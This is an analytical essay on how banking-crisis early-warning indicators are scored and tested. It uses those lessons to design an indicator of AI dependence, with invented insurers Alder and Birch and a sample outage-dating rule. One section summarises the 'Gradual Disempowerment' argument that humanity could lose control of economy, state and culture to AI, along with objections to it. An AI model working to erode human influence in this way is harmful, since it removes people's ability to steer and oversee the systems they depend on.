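The household debt service ratio did best on its own, even though it was available for only 27 jurisdictions, often starting in the mid-1990s. Also requiring a recent housing boom lowered every ratio. With this condition, the debt threshold fell from 9 points to 4 for the credit gap and from 1.8 to 0.4 for the total debt service ratio.

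Indicators with different samples are hard to compare, so the BIS economists repeated the test on the 19 crises for which they had all four series. The ratios rose, to 22.7% for the household debt service ratio and 32.6% for the credit gap, but the thresholds did not change. The BIS takes this as a sign that the thresholds are robust. The unchanged threshold is weak evidence for the household series, because its longest sample already contained the same 19 crises. It is stronger evidence for the credit gap, whose sample shrank from 30 crises to 19.

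### A low ratio is not a crisis probability

The BIS study describes a noise-to-signal ratio of 20% as one false crisis call for every five correct ones. That would be true only if pre-crisis quarters were as common as normal ones. The invented sample has 240 pre-crisis quarters and 1,200 normal ones. The indicator signals in 60% of the pre-crisis quarters and 12% of the normal ones, so its ratio is also 20%, but it produces 144 correct signals and 144 false ones.

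The correct conversion follows from the table. The odds of a crisis after a signal are A to B. A equals the hit rate times the number of pre-crisis quarters, and B equals the false-alarm rate times the number of normal quarters. Dividing one by the other gives:

```
odds of a crisis after a signal  =  prior odds / noise-to-signal ratio
```

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the indicator. If one quarter in six is a pre-crisis quarter, they are 1 to 5, or 0.2. With a ratio of 0.2, the odds after a signal are 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. Rarer crises give lower probabilities, even for the best ratio in the BIS study:

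| Share of quarters that are pre-crisis | Probability after a signal, ratio of 20% | Probability after a signal, ratio of 11.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 31% |

The first figure matches the BIS rule of thumb that a crisis follows a signal about half the time, but the match is partly luck. Thirty crises with 12 pre-crisis quarters each make 360 quarters. Complete data for 42 countries from 1980 to mid-2017 would cover about 6,300 quarters. Even if half of those were missing, the pre-crisis share would be closer to one in nine than one in six. The BIS cautions that the 50% figure is much more sensitive to the sample than its thresholds are.

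The formula is also exact only if both rates are calculated by counting quarters. For the invented indicator, counting hits by crisis gave a ratio of 15%. With prior odds of 0.2, the formula would then give a probability of 57%, but the true share in the table is 50%. Putting the published BIS ratios straight into the formula will tend to overstate the danger for the same reason.

No historical record shows what share of years come shortly before an AI crisis, so any probability attached to a warning signal about dependence on AI would rest on an assumed prior. Lowering that prior from one year in six to one in 20 cuts the probability by more than half.

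### How much thirty crises can show

An indicator that caught 20 of 30 past crises has an observed hit rate of 67%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 81%. The same record could therefore come from an indicator that catches anywhere from about half of all crises to about four in five.

The differences between indicators are also uncertain. The credit gap caught 24 of its 30 crises, which gives an interval of 63% to 90% for its hit rate. The household debt service ratio caught 13 of 19, which gives an interval of 46% to 85%. The two intervals mostly overlap. Borio and Drehmann point out that with their 13 crises, catching one more raised the hit rate by 7.7 percentage points.

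Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats crises as independent, and 12 of the 19 in the common BIS sample belong to the global crisis of 2007–09. If household debt was a weakness specific to that boom, it would still look like a good predictor because it would be counted as correct 12 times. BIS economists checked this by testing the years before and after 2000 separately, and the household debt service ratio exceeded its threshold before four of the six earlier crises. That is encouraging, but six crises are too few to settle much.

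To get more events, Alessi and Detken predicted costly asset-price booms instead of banking crises. They identified booms in the combined price of shares, homes and commercial property in 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. Of the 45 booms with enough later data, they classed 29 as costly, meaning that GDP growth over the next three years fell at least three percentage points short of its potential. That is nearly as many events as the BIS found in 42 countries, and the 16 milder booms serve as a comparison group. But an indicator that predicts costly booms may not predict banking crises. Someone building an AI indicator could make the same trade-off by predicting service outages, which are more common than AI disasters.

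### Signals that come too early

A score also depends on the length of the forecast horizon. Suppose an indicator comes on six years before a crisis and stays on until the crisis starts. With a three-year horizon, the last 12 quarters count as correct and the first 12 as false alarms, even though all of them pointed to the same growing weakness. The British credit gap behaved much like this before 1991 and 2007. According to the BIS, signals that come too early are the main reason the credit gap has a higher noise-to-signal ratio than the debt service ratio.

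A longer horizon would count more of these early signals as correct, but with a horizon of 20 years, nearly any signal would eventually be correct and the score would mean little. Acting on early signals is also politically difficult. Drehmann and Juselius note that booms are popular, since people are making money and more families can buy homes. An authority that tightens many years too soon faces growing criticism and may lose the support it needs later.

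Other false alarms are never followed by a crisis, but some of these are still useful. Germany's credit gap signalled a systemic crisis around 2000, and none came. Drehmann argues that German banks were under enough stress in the early 2000s to justify building up capital beforehand and releasing it then. A scoring table counts a signal like this as a false alarm even if it was right about the weakness. It would also count a false alarm if an authority acted on a signal and prevented the crisis, so an indicator could score worse over time because people used it well.

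### What an authority needs besides a good score

The BIS study sets three further requirements: timing, stability and ease of interpretation. It takes all three from Drehmann and Juselius, whose published paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), turns timing and stability into statistical criteria. They compute the AUC separately for readings taken one quarter before crises, two quarters before, and so on, which shows when an indicator is informative as well as how informative it is. The BIS figures for the common sample of 19 crises include these:

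| Indicator | 12 quarters before | 8 quarters before | 4 quarters before | 1 quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total debt service ratio | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Property price gap | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Cross-border claims | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Indicators that do well towards the left of the table are more useful because policymakers need time to act. Data arrive late, committees like to watch a trend before acting, and banks then have up to a year to raise capital. Drehmann and Juselius therefore want a signal at least one year but no more than five years before a crisis. They accept that signals in the final year may come too late for major preventive steps, but still count them as correct. Cross-border claims are doubtful because three years ahead their AUC is not reliably better than chance.

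Stability means that an indicator should not become less accurate as the crisis approaches. The property price gap fails this test because its AUC falls from 0.72 two years before a crisis to 0.43 in the last quarter, slightly worse than chance. All three debt series in the table have a higher AUC one quarter before a crisis than three years before it. A signal that switches on and off is also hard to act on, since an authority that raised capital requirements in response would have to explain why the warning had gone.

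The third requirement is practical, because officials are likely to ignore a signal that they cannot explain to themselves or to the public. Simple indicators also have a statistical advantage. A complicated model can more easily fit the chance features of a few dozen crises, which would raise its score on past crises without improving its warnings.

On this point, BIS economists have since moved towards the debt service ratio. Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy, in *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit* (2024), argue that the ratio fluctuates around a stable level, so an official can spot unusually high payments without first estimating a trend. Credit-based indicators need the trend, and their economic meaning is less clear. Even so, the 2018 study subtracted each country's 20-year average from its debt service ratio, because the normal level differs between countries.

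## Testing an indicator in real time and out of sample

An indicator's good score on past crises can mislead if an economist computed the indicator with information that nobody had at the time. A real-time test avoids this problem by recomputing the indicator for each past date from the data available on that date. The score can also mislead if she chose the indicator's series and thresholds to fit the same crises on which she scores it. An out-of-sample test avoids this by scoring the indicator on crises that were not used to design it.

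A real-time test compares an indicator's first reading for a quarter with later readings for the same quarter. Unlike an out-of-sample test, it does not require any crises to have occurred, so anyone who starts publishing an index of AI dependence could run one within a few years.

### Readings that change afterwards

An old reading of the credit-to-GDP gap can change because statistical offices revise the credit and GDP figures, and because each new quarter of data moves the estimated trend. Running the filter in 2010 gives a different trend for 2005 than running it in 2005 did.

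Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured how much revisions to the data and the trend change the gap for the United States. The revisions were as large as the gap, and most came from the trend rather than the underlying data. A gap first estimated at 5 points can therefore be revised to 0 or 10. They also estimated the effects of requiring a capital buffer because of a mistaken gap. Interest rates on loans would rise only modestly, but banks might cut lending substantially.

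Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, tracked every estimate of the credit-to-GDP gap for a given quarter, from the first to the latest, in 43 countries. The estimates often kept changing long after the two or three years within which economists had generally expected revisions to settle. In 37% of cases the sign of the first estimate did not hold, so a country that had seemed to be borrowing too much later seemed to be borrowing too little, or the reverse. The suggested capital buffer changed about as often, by an average of 0.73% of risk-weighted assets, more than a quarter of the 2.5% maximum. In Belgium, the first estimates implied a need for extra capital from the mid-1990s to 2005, but later estimates for the same years put credit well below its trend.

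Quast blames the smoothing parameter of 400,000, which makes the trend almost a straight line. The credit ratio may behave more like a random walk, in which each quarter's unexpected change is permanent and the series has no trend line to return to. Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang showed in 1981 that fitting a straight line to a random walk creates cycles that are not in the data. The line also shifts with each new observation, which changes all the past gaps. To check this explanation, she generated 5,000 artificial series from each of three known processes, one of them a random walk, and compared the revisions with those in the real data. The Basel filter behaved much as a straight-line trend would.

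Her alternative is the change in the credit ratio over two years. Its value for 2005 depends on the ratios in 2003 and 2005 and hardly at all on what happens later. With this measure, the suggested buffers needed fewer and smaller corrections. The ECB's composite indicator also uses changes over two or three years.

### Why a revised gap can still predict

Defenders of the credit gap accept that its estimates change a good deal as later data arrive, but reply that only the value officials first see has to be high before crises. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested this by comparing the usual one-sided gap, which uses only data up to each date, with a two-sided gap, which also uses later data. The two-sided gap gave better warning only in the last year before a crisis. At the longer horizons that matter for policy, the one-sided gap was much better.

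Later data can make the warning worse, because they raise the estimated trend for the early years of a boom. Suppose credit starts to surge in 2003 and the crisis comes in 2008. A trend estimated in 2012 takes the high ratios of 2006 and 2007 into account, so it is already climbing in 2003 and leaves only a small gap. A trend estimated in 2003 uses no data from the later boom years, so the gap opens at once. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy*, Giese, Andersen and colleagues found this pattern in Britain, where the one-sided gap picked up the booms of the late 1980s and mid-2000s somewhat earlier than the two-sided gap did.

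Most tests described as "real time" are only quasi real time, because they cut today's data off at a past date but don't use the figures officials had then. Giese and colleagues collected the successive versions of the British figures published from December 2004 onwards. Revisions had changed the credit ratio substantially but the gap between the ratio and its trend much less, because they tended to go in the same direction quarter after quarter and so moved the trend too. Giese and colleagues also found that the gap had signalled before all three episodes of British bank distress since the late 1960s, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee future success.

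This reply answers Edge and Meisenzahl on prediction but does not remove Quast's worry about credibility. An authority that raised capital requirements in 2005 may have to defend the decision in 2008, when the same method no longer shows a boom in 2005. It can protect itself a little by archiving every reading as first published, along with the data behind it. The readings and data for an AI index should be archived in the same way from the first edition, particularly if survey questions and samples keep changing.

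### Predicting crises the indicator has not seen

An out-of-sample test copies the position of an official who has to decide without knowing what comes next:

1. Choose a cut-off date and set aside everything after it.
2. Calibrate on the earlier data, which means choosing the series, their weights and the threshold.
3. Freeze those choices and compute the signal for the period after the cut-off.
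4. Score the signals against the crises that followed.

In a recursive version, the economist moves the cut-off forward by one quarter, recalibrates with the extra data, records the new signal, and repeats these steps to the end of the sample. Each signal then uses exactly the evidence that an official would have had at the time.

The second step is easy to get wrong. With a forecast horizon of 12 quarters, a forecaster at the start of 2006 cannot know whether the end of 2004 was a normal period, because a crisis might still come in 2007. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, therefore calibrate a forecast for the first quarter of 2006 on data that end in the first quarter of 2003, unless a crisis has since broken out and shown which quarters preceded it. A test that labelled 2004 as a pre-crisis year would have used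 information that was not available at the time of the forecast.

Borio and Drehmann ran the simpler version with one cut-off. They took thresholds calibrated on their 13 crises up to 2003 and applied them to the same 18 countries for 2004 to 2008, using the signal that combines the credit gap with either property or share prices. They counted seven countries as having had a crisis, on the strict definition that more than one large bank had failed or needed public capital. With a three-year horizon, the results for 2004 to 2008 were:

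| Thresholds for credit, property and share price gaps | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 15 and 40 | 4 of 7 | 35% | 62% |
| 6, 20 and 60 | 2 of 7 | 18% | 62% |
| 6, 25 and 60 | 1 of 7 | 4% | 27% |

The thresholds in the last row had caught 9 of the 13 earlier crises with the same 4% false-alarm rate. After 2003 they caught only the American crisis, and only when the economists used an index of house prices in ten big cities. On that index the US property gap passed 25% as early as 2004, while on a broader national index it peaked at nearly 16%. The lowest thresholds missed only countries whose banks lost money abroad, such as Germany, but an official in 2004 would have had no particular reason to choose them.

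A second signal, built from credit and share prices alone, never came on in the 2000s. On the earlier crises, it had done slightly better than the signal that included property prices, catching 10 of the 13 with a noise-to-signal ratio of 6%. In those crises, share prices typically peaked about two years before property prices, so a past share boom served as a proxy for a property boom. In the 2000s the gap was longer, with shares peaking at the start of the decade and property in about 2006.

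Borio and Drehmann find the exercise encouraging overall, and catching four of seven crises before a historic crash has some value. False alarms also weighed heavily in the test, because the short period contained few normal years and some signals came too early to count. However, the test benefited from some hindsight, because Borio and Drehmann published the version with property prices in 2009, when it was obvious that housing had been at the centre of the crisis. Earlier studies had recognised that property mattered but lacked the data, which makes the addition less suspicious.

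### When a better fit gives worse warnings

A flexible statistical method can fit past crises almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting the next one. Beutel and colleagues compared a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, with four machine-learning methods. Their sample included 22 crises in 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016. All the methods used the same ten indicators, including credit, house prices, investment and the current account. The first score in the table is for the data used to fit each model, and the second is from a recursive test that starts in the third quarter of 2005. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always or never signalling a crisis.

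| Method | Score on the data it was fitted to | Score on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, went from nearly perfect to worthless. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that it fitted chance features of particular crises as well as what the crises had in common. They explain why a score of 0.99 should have aroused suspicion. If the true probability of a crisis were 80% half the time and 20% the other half, even someone who knew these probabilities would miss a fifth of the crises and give false alarms in a fifth of the normal periods. The best possible score would therefore be 0.6, and a model that scored much higher must have fitted chance events.

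Other researchers found that machine learning beat logit models, and the disagreement is partly about how to test them. Several of these researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the sample and predicts it from the rest. Indicator readings for neighbouring quarters are nearly identical and countries often have crises together, so the held-back part may closely resemble the part used to fit the model. Separating the two parts by a strict cut-off date removes much of this problem. Another study used a recursive test and still found machine learning better, but more than 95% of its pre-crisis quarters came after the cut-off, so its models were first fitted on very few of them.

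The crisis of 2007–09 dominates the later data and happened to follow the pattern of credit and house prices that the logit model had learned, so the model's better score on those data doesn't mean it was improving. When Beutel and colleagues fitted the model to data from 2005 onwards and used it to predict the earlier decades, its score fell to 0.27. They also left out crises that came purely from abroad, which a model of domestic conditions couldn't be expected to predict but which an authority would still have to face.

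### Disputes about the filter

The econometrician James Hamilton argued in 2018 against ever using the Hodrick-Prescott filter. He proposed a regression that predicts the credit ratio from its values several years earlier, and defined the gap as the part the regression fails to predict. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, accept many of his criticisms but argue for choosing whichever gap gives the best warning. They compared the methods using quasi-real-time data covering 41 economies and 27 crises.

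Drehmann and Yetman's results depended heavily on how they ran the regression. When they estimated it separately for each country, the real-time gap performed badly. During the American boom of the early 2000s, for example, the regression was fitted to the rising ratio and so predicted further rises, which kept the gap small. With all countries in one regression, the AUC was 0.16 higher on average. An earlier study had estimated separate regressions on data from the whole period. Drehmann and Yetman found that this version had no detectable power to predict crises in real time.

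The best regression gap had an AUC of 0.80, against 0.77 for the standard credit gap. With either gap, about 30% of the calls were wrong, counting both signals in normal times and missing signals before crises. An authority that followed one of them mechanically for ten years could expect about three years of wrong calls, and choosing the better gap would correct only one calendar quarter of them. The uncertainty about whether a boom is dangerous at all is far larger than the difference between the two gaps.

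The smoothing parameter is also disputed. Kauko and Tölö (2020), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, point out that the standard value of 400,000 came from less than three decades of data. Half of the 24 post-war crises in their data began in 2007 or 2008, and they regard these as national versions of one event. They therefore used almost 150 years of annual bank lending data from 15 countries, leaving out Germany and Japan, where inflation had wiped out old debts. The best value was equivalent to about 26,000 in quarterly data, which would imply that credit cycles last about twice as long as business cycles, rather than four times as long.

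The improvement was small and could easily be due to chance. Over the whole period, the AUC was 0.63 with the lower value and 0.61 with the standard one. The difference between periods is more important. The standard gap had an AUC of 0.77 for crises after 1980 but only 0.61 for those before the Second World War. The older crises are a kind of out-of-sample test, since nobody used them to design the gap, and it did only somewhat better on them than a coin toss.

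### A dangerous boom or a new normal level

The most serious objection concerns structural change, a lasting shift in how the economy works. Credit may rise quickly because lenders have become reckless, or because a reform has given safe borrowers access to mortgages for the first time. In the second case, the ratio may settle at a higher level. The gap measures how far credit has moved from its past, so it cannot easily be used to distinguish the two cases while credit is still rising.

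Take a country whose credit ratio has been 100% for decades. After a reform, it rises steadily to 130% over five years and stays there, with no crisis. The Basel method gives these results:

| Years since the rise began | Credit ratio | One-sided gap (points) | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112% | 9.2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 130% | 15.8 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 130% | 7.5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 130% | −0.6 | 0 |
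| 15 | 130% | −5.7 | 0 |

The gap is above 2 points for more than eight years, and all those quarters count as false alarms. If the same rise had been a reckless boom, the first five years would look identical. The error then reverses, because the trend extrapolates the earlier growth and keeps climbing after the ratio has levelled off. In year 15, a new and dangerous boom would have to add almost 6 points to the ratio before the gap returned to zero. Quast's two-year change avoids this after-effect because it would be back at zero by year 7, but it would also have signalled during the harmless rise.

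Borio and Drehmann note that reforms and innovations often accompany booms and support the belief that the economy can grow faster, which makes it hard to say when credit has gone too far. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that a steady rise in credit becomes part of the trend and does no harm, while a rapid one triggers a warning. That is reasonable if rapid growth is usually dangerous, but some countries do catch up quickly. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis advise officials to consult other indicators in such cases, and concede that no mechanical rule will settle the question.

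Even a good past record would not settle whether an indicator will keep working, because an out-of-sample test relies on crises after the cut-off resembling those before it. Kauko and Tölö suggest that the size of gap that signals a given risk depends on regulation, financial development and other slowly changing conditions. A fixed threshold can therefore go out of date even if the economist chose it well. Share prices stopped being a useful warning in a similar way, when the delay between share and property peaks grew from about two years to five or more.

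This is the objection that matters most for AI. Credit ratios change over decades and countries have booms at different times, so economists can compare countries. AI use has spread within a few years and in many countries at once, so even a large sample of countries might amount to little more than a single observation. Any trend from the early 2020s would start close to zero, and almost any later figure would be far above it. The gap between AI use and its trend would therefore signal a warning for years, whether or not anything was wrong.

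Suppose the share of claims settled by AI rose identically at two insurers, Alder and Birch, from zero to 80% over five years. Alder changed how it works but kept a tested fallback, while Birch lost its fallback. The gap between the share and its trend would be the same at both insurers throughout. Once the share stopped rising, the gaps would shrink and eventually turn negative, and an official might conclude that the risk had passed. Yet Birch would still be unable to settle claims without its AI system.

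Removing the trend is therefore harder to justify for dependence than for credit. Economists subtract the trend in credit because they believe part of the long rise is harmless. Even for credit, Giese and colleagues point out that the level may matter as well, since an economy with more debt is more vulnerable to shocks. For dependence, a high level that has lasted for years may be more dangerous than a recent rise, because the people who remember the old way of working will have left. An indicator of AI dependence should measure the level and include something that differs between Alder and Birch.

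## Deciding which AI event the indicator should warn of

An indicator of AI dependence can be right or wrong only if someone has defined the event it is meant to precede. Economists who study banking crises can look up countries and years in published lists, but the compilers had to choose the rules for those lists, and the lists disagree.

### How economists date a banking crisis

The most widely used list comes from Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*. They count 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. A crisis starts in the first year in which a country's banks show serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and its government intervenes on a large scale. Intervention is large enough if the government has taken at least three of these six measures:

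1. It froze deposits or closed the banks for a time.
2. It nationalised important banks.
3. It spent at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks.
4. It gave banks emergency funds worth at least 5% of their deposits and foreign liabilities.
5. It guaranteed bank debts on a significant scale.
6. It bought bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP.

Very heavy losses count as a systemic crisis even without the intervention, for instance if banks holding a fifth of the system's assets close. Laeven and Valencia describe all these thresholds as "based on judgment".

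Credit Suisse is a borderline case under the rule. The bank held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets when it failed in March 2023, and UBS took it over with a state guarantee. The Swiss National Bank had injected emergency funds equal to 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5% threshold, and the government spent nothing on restructuring. Laeven and Valencia therefore leave the episode out. Another half a point of emergency funds would have met only one of the three measures they require. Still, an economist with a looser rule could reasonably include Switzerland, and an indicator that had signalled there in 2021 would then have a hit instead of a false alarm.

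The list also changes over time. Laeven and Valencia (2018), in *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*, counted 151 crises up to 2017. The new edition adds 13 episodes, eight of which began between 2014 and 2016, a period the older edition already covered. Several were in oil-producing countries hit by the fall in oil prices. A signal in Angola in 2013 would be a false alarm on the older list but a correct warning on the newer one.

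Lists of crises by different economists differ even more. Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises*, compared three lists for 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. Gerard Caprio and colleagues classed 435 country-years as systemic crises, and Laeven and Valencia classed 353, but only 239 were on both lists, or 44% of the country-years on at least one of the two.

Researchers disagree, for example, about the dates of the savings and loan crisis, in which many American mortgage lenders failed. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff date it from 1984 to 1991, Caprio and colleagues from 1988 to 1991, and Laeven and Valencia to 1988 alone. Suppose an indicator with a three-year forecast horizon gave warnings from 1981 to 1983. The warnings are all correct if the crisis began in 1984 and all false alarms if it began in 1988. Chaudron and de Haan warn that early-warning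 models may give unreliable signals when the dates are inconsistent. They also report that dating crises by government action has been criticised because governments often act late and central banks sometimes solve the problem before the government has to act.

European authorities tried to combine measurement with judgement. *A new database for financial crises in European countries* (Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues, 2017) started from an index of financial stress and then drew on experts at national and European authorities. The resulting database has three dates for each event: when it started, when the authorities stopped managing it, and when the system was back to normal (Open Risk Manual, *European Financial Crises Database*).

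Duprey, Klaus and Peltonen (2015), in *Dating systemic financial stress episodes in the EU countries*, wanted a method that anyone could reproduce, so they built a stress index from share prices, government bond yields and exchange rates and used a statistical model to pick out periods of high stress. They called a period systemic if it lasted at least a year and included six months in a row in which both GDP and industrial production fell. The resulting 68 episodes in 27 countries include every banking crisis on the Laeven and Valencia list for those countries, but roughly one in six appears on none of the expert lists they checked. A mechanical rule is quicker and more transparent than a panel of experts, but it can only pick up stress that shows in the chosen series, which here leave out house prices.

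Even a good measure may not date a crisis precisely. In *Identifying Banking Crises* (2018), Baron, Verner and Xiong used crashes in bank shares in 46 countries since 1870 and found that crises unfold over one to three years. Their later work also identified banking crises that other economists had forgotten.

Anyone who defines an AI event will have to choose equally arbitrary thresholds. But they can choose them before they know how the indicator performs, and they can publish the events that fell just short so that others can try different thresholds.

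### Four candidates

A useful event is one that people can observe and date. It should also happen more than once, since a single case says little about an indicator, and it helps if the damage can be reversed, because then countries recover and can be observed again. Four possible AI events do very differently on these tests:

| Event | Can people observe it? | Can they date it? | Does it repeat? | Is it reversible? |
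|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of a widely used AI service | Yes, at once | To the hour | Yes | Usually |
| A common error in a model that many rely on | Often late | Yes, but there are several possible dates | Yes | The model yes, the harm partly |
| Discovery that people can no longer do a task | Only when they have to do it | Only the discovery | Yes, and on purpose | Slowly |
| Slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture | Only as a level | No | No | Perhaps not |

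A sudden loss of AI service is the best candidate, but the indicator should warn of an outage that leaves critical work undone. The outage itself is only the trigger, and if every insurer had kept its old software and practised using it, as Alder did, the same outage would be a nuisance.

An error shared by many firms is harder to date. Suppose an update in March causes the AI systems of 20 insurers to undervalue water damage, and a customer's lawyer uncovers this in October of the following year. A signal that came on in between would be too late if the event is dated to the update, but a successful warning if it is dated to the discovery 19 months later. Whichever date is used, the record of errors will also be biased, because firms that have kept staff who can check the model will find more errors than firms that have not. The most dependent country may therefore have the fewest recorded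 errors. To avoid this, auditors would have to check samples of decisions in every country, however dependent it was.

Lost skill often comes to light in an emergency. A hospital may learn when its AI triage system fails that no nurse on the shift has sorted patients unaided for years. The date of the discovery is clear, but the skill faded long before. Managers can discover such losses earlier by holding drills, which they can repeat at will. But a drill measures fallback capacity, which an indicator of dependence should already include, so testing the indicator against drills would partly compare fallback capacity with itself.

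### A sample dating rule for the loss of a service

The rule below follows the pattern of the banking lists. All the thresholds are illustrative, and no evidence yet favours them over others.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Duration | Organisations in a country cannot use an AI service for at least 48 hours in a row, whatever the cause |
| Reach | These organisations normally do at least 20% of the country's work in a critical field, such as hospital care, payments or insurance claims |
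| Severity | During the loss, at least 25% of the country's normal daily work in that field misses its deadline as a result |
| Start | The hour in which the service failed, once all three conditions have been met |
| End | Two dates: when the service returned, and when the overdue work was back to its earlier level |
| Grouping | Losses with the same cause within 30 days count as one event, even across countries |
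| Near misses | Losses that meet two of the three conditions go on a separate list |

The two end dates matter because clearing a backlog can take much longer than the outage itself, as it did at Birch.

Alder and Birch also show how the severity threshold works. Suppose that every insurer in a country uses the same AI provider and loses it for five working days. A firm like Alder fails to settle 20% of its daily claims on time, and a firm like Birch fails to settle 70%. If all the insurers are like Alder, the outage is a near miss. If one claim in ten belongs to a firm like Birch, the national share reaches 25% and the outage becomes an event:

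```
0.9 × 20%  +  0.1 × 70%  =  25%
```

With a severity threshold of 50%, firms like Birch would have to handle 60% of all claims before an event counted. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how far fallbacks must decay before the record contains any events.

The severity figure has to come from counts of late work. If officials estimated it from the same survey answers about fallback plans used for the indicator, the indicator would seem to predict the event even if the answers were false.

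The rule also changes what counts as a false alarm. A country may be badly dependent on AI for ten years without losing a service, and in that case the high reading is never tested. An economist could exclude periods without a loss and check whether losses met the severity condition more often where the reading was high. This test is narrower than the one for banking crises, but it matches the indicator's purpose.

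### The argument that people could lose influence gradually

The fourth candidate comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue from six premises that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without any AI system trying to seize power.

The first claim is that the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. All three have also produced slavery, famine or genocide. Kulveit and colleagues accept that history is full of abhorrent outcomes, but argue that there was a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

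The second premise explains the limit. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but the systems also need people to function. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence, since these states live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample because it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it was already a democracy before it found oil. Oil money also replaces only the taxpayers, while AI might replace the officials and soldiers as well.

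The third premise is that both kinds of influence will weaken if AI takes over human work and thinking. People who lose their wages also lose most of their power as consumers. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved to other jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines automated narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people in almost all mental work. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this forecast. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, so skills could start to fade before any survey shows AI in use.

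The fourth premise is that some incentives in these systems are already bad for people, and AI could pursue them more effectively. Companies already tune online content to hold attention, and AI could search for what is addictive much faster. The fifth is that the systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The sixth is the conclusion that if all three systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

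The milder form of that outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off, perhaps better off than now, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. The more severe form is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The main objection to such scenarios is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out collective action, conflict and changes of mind. On his account, they therefore describe a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects real paths to branch, stall or reverse, sometimes because people react to the mere expectation of advanced AI.

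Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They say that firms and states that hold back from AI will lose out to those that don't, and that a remedy in one system can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens no longer go hungry, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. This reply shows how resistance could backfire but not that it usually would, and neither side can yet measure how strong the opposing forces are. Jedlička uses historical analogies mainly to suggest possibilities. The argument is best taken as a reason to monitor human influence, without treating its loss as the default forecast.

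### Why this loss has no start date

An outage starts at a definite time, whereas *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no "single defining event". Small disruptions may weaken society until a shock causes a collapse. The collapse could be dated, but that date would come too late to help, and it would probably be the only one.

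Any threshold chosen to mark the start of the loss of influence would be arbitrary. If labour's share of GDP falls from 60% by one percentage point a year, the loss begins after 10 years with a threshold of 50% and after 30 years with a threshold of 30%, but nothing in particular happens in either year. Worse, an indicator that signals when the share falls to 55% would predict the 50% threshold perfectly, five years ahead, because both numbers come from the same line. This would not be evidence that the indicator works, as it is when the credit gap predicts a banking crisis, because the credit gap can fail to do so.

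A milestone such as the first year in which a state collects more tax from AI companies than from workers would be easier to date, but the argument has not yet established whether reaching it reduces citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there are few external reference points for measuring how well these systems serve people.

An authority can therefore publish the level of human influence, using series such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, but it cannot say how often a high reading has been right. It should keep that series separate from an indicator of outage risk. Alder would do well on the outage indicator because it has a tested fallback, but it would look the same as Birch on a measure of who makes the decisions.

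### What four quiet years prove

Generative AI came into wide use at the end of 2022, so the record without an AI crisis is about four years long. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much comfort this should give. If crises occur independently at a constant yearly rate, the probability of seeing none in T years is:

```
probability of no crisis  =  e^(−rate × T)
```

At 95% confidence, the highest crisis rate compatible with the record is the rate at which a period this long would pass without a crisis only 5% of the time. That rate is about 3 divided by T, the length of the record in years. For four years, the bound is 0.75 a year, or three crises every four years. This rules out very little, since a country that averaged one AI crisis every ten years would have a 67% chance of getting through four years without one.

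Observing forty countries for four years gives 160 country-years, which lowers the bound to about 0.02 a year for each country. The BIS sample for the credit gap had 30 banking crises in at most 1,575 country-years, a rate of at least 0.019. A record with no AI crises would therefore still be compatible with AI crises being about as frequent as banking crises.

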